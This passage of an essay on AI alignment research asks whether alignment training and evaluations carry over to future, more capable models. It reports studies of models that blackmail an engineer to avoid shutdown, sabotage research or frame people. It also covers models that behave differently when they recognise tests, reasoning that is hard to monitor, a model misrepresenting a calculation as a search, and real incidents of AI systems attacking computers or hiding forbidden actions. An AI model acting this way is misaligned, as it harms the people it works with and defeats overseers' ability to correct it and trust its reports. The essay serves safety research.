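A measure can also stop tracking the goal once someone works hard to improve the score. A police force under pressure to lower reported crime can do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Users' ratings similarly misled OpenAI about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

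Sometimes tests miss a danger because nobody knows to look for it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works as promised. Its owner puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. Nobody asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention this. Once the plans are public, someone is bound to work it out, and then anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home. Every test of the generator had succeeded, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the danger.

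Wentworth argues that people who asked an AI which questions they were forgetting would still have to recognise a good question when they saw it. A medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder, for example, would see only an odd mixture of ingredients until it exploded.

A better reply is that people can test their own ability to find hidden problems. Researchers can deliberately give a model a fault and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind. Its method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and AI investigators who used it did better than those using other methods. Developers can therefore improve the search for hidden faults by trial and error too. But researchers can only plant kinds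 of fault they have thought of, so this works better against the executive's problem than against the garage bomb.

### Alignment training that carried over

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, where some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to study which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. The experiments mainly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the tests became public.

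Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then trained copies of it further in different ways.

| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
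| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data consisted of ordinary chats in which a user had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, whereas in the tests the AI had the dilemma and could act on it. Despite this difference, training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

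In other experiments, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Training on cases similar to the test helped less than the scores suggested. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this approach can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, which is the same problem Wentworth's executive had with the dashboard.

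This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to very different situations. The exact figures may overstate how well the best method works, because the researchers tried many datasets and compared them on the same tests. The broader assessment makes it unlikely that the improvement was only luck. But these experiments mostly varied the situation, not the model's ability. Kutasov and colleagues applied their techniques to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but say they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale.

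Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

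The two accounts are compatible. In the May experiments, the obvious approach worked badly, and researchers needed many attempts to find one that worked well. Lindsey's statement suggests that even after this discovery, developers could not rely on new training to generalise. The statement weakens the case for assuming T is high, but it doesn't show that T must stay low, since researchers can keep looking for better methods.

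Developers also have trouble predicting what a model will learn from its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave the same alignment training to two models that had first learned from different documents about how they should behave. The models ended up with different values. Training that works on one model could therefore teach something else to a successor whose earlier training was different.

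The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this problem to teaching a program to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, differs only slightly from the training examples. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a much harder test. According to the essay, most tests of AI are like the first case, while hoping that a chatbot's training would prepare it to run the world is like the second.

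People can therefore think well of today's models and still worry about later ones, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). One reason to worry, according to a post by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), is that as models become smarter, they use higher-level concepts and work in settings less like their training, so it becomes harder to know how they will apply the values they learned.

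### Models that recognise a test

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in a fraction r of all other cases. If it recognises a fraction q of tests, developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of r(1 − q). If q is 20%, the rate in real use is only 1.25 times the measured one. If q is 90%, it is ten times as high, and if q is 99%, a hundred times. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

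Longterm Wiki, which summarises other people's research, describes two results from 2025. Training OpenAI's o3 model against secretly breaking rules reduced this from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That rise is far too small to explain the improvement by itself. When researchers weakened an internal signal connected with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%, so at least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

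Models can learn to recognise tests without any training on them. OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that during one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage was meant only to make the model more capable and included no alignment tests. In several tests, however, o3 reasoned increasingly about who might be checking its work, yet misbehaved about as often as before. The simple formula is therefore a warning about what could happen, and developers can't use it to correct their results.

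When a model stops mentioning checks and rewards in its reasoning, it is hard to tell why. In one test, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of cases near the end of that stage, but in only 0.7% by the time of its release. The share of cases in which its stated reasoning mentioned checks and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped stating such thoughts. The second explanation is plausible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so.

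This problem may get worse as models improve. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If the problem does get worse, a drop in stated recognition from one generation to the next would be weak evidence that recognition itself had dropped.

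One remedy is to build tests from real conversations so that they resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some traditional tests.

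Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used this method to predict how often the model would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across these predictions and later checks on other GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method would also have revealed a fault that OpenAI hadn't thought to look for, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

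These results greatly weaken the claim that tests can't predict real behaviour. But OpenAI made the predictions by running the new model itself, so the results show that lessons carry over from a simulation to ordinary use, but not whether they carry over from a weaker model to a stronger one. The method also can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. An opportunity to seize power would be much rarer than that, so last month's conversations probably wouldn't contain one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI really could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". A model might be unable to tell a simulated request for a recipe from a real one, but still notice the first time it received a dangerous input.

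### Help from earlier AI systems

Even if old lessons stop applying, AI might help people learn new ones quickly enough. In the usual plan, each generation of AI helps align a slightly more capable successor, and people hand over more of the research as the systems improve, so no single step has to be large.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and making things up. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one with about half an hour of training. They knew which tests would score their methods but could not see the questions. For each fault, the researchers also used one test that the agents were not told about.

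The best-scoring methods improved results on the secret test for all ten faults, and the improvement held on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on. When the agents worked towards only one test instead of several, the results did not generalise, which fits Wentworth's warning about relying on a single measure.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' result is still impressive given that they cost about $4 an hour to run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that AI agents outperformed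 human researchers on a problem more relevant here, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic compares this to people overseeing an AI smarter than they are.

Both projects gave the agents a score to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no reliable score. Someone has to decide what a laboratory result implies about a more capable system, and whether the combined evidence is strong enough to justify releasing it. People often judge such questions wrongly, and AI trained to win their approval would tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the AI had no hidden goals.

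Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute also worry that AI-produced studies will share mistakes. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share an assumption because they have the same training.

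Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" after experiments failed to find it. With a powerful AI, an overconfident safety assessment could lead to a fatal release before anyone found the error. The plan also needs every handover to succeed. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%, though a later generation could catch an earlier mistake.

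AI help looks very promising for fixing faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues seem to have accepted this limit, since a later version of their paper's title drops "reliably" and refers to "well-characterized" failures. There is much less evidence that people can use AI to determine when a new system is safe enough. Better tests and fixes for today's faults would raise T, but an overconfident assessment could lead people to act as if T were higher than it is.

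### Measurements across generations

Developers could measure how long lessons last. Before training each new model, they would settle the details of their best alignment methods and record which faults they expected and how often. They would then train two versions of the model, one with the old methods and one without, and have an outside group test both on new scenarios. Comparing smaller versions first would reduce the cost.

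Suppose an alignment method removes 95% of a certain fault in the model it was developed on, 90% in the next generation and 80% in the one after. The share that remains doubles with each generation. If that trend continued, the method would remove only 20% of the fault two generations later. A method that kept removing 95% as models became far more capable would be strong evidence that iteration works, especially if developers had also changed how they trained the models.

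The outside group would also count serious faults that nobody had predicted, because old methods can keep working on old faults while new ones appear. If the group found 30 separate serious faults in new models and earlier lessons had dealt with all of them, researchers could be about 95% confident that such lessons deal with at least 90% of serious faults. Showing that the share was at least 99% would take about 300 faults, and 99.9% about 3,000. Developers may never find that many distinct serious faults. The series could therefore easily show that T was too low, but it could hardly establish the 99.9% needed in the bottom row of the first table.

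Each generation would need two further checks. One would compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and look for signs in its internal activity as well as its words that it recognises tests. The other would plant faults in a new model and ask people to find them with help from older AI systems. If they found fewer faults as the gap between the old and new systems grew, that would show how large a step each generation could safely take. According to its *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI already uses fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, so developers could build on existing methods.

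Knowing what causes a fault would be more useful than knowing only its trend. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. If measurements from one generation of models correctly predicted which traits would spread in the next, predictions about a model that nobody had trained yet would deserve more trust.

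All the models in the series would still have to be too weak to take over, so the series could not rule out a sudden change in behaviour when a model first had a real chance to seize power. Like Fermi with his pile, developers would have to assume that the same rules applied on both sides of the danger point.
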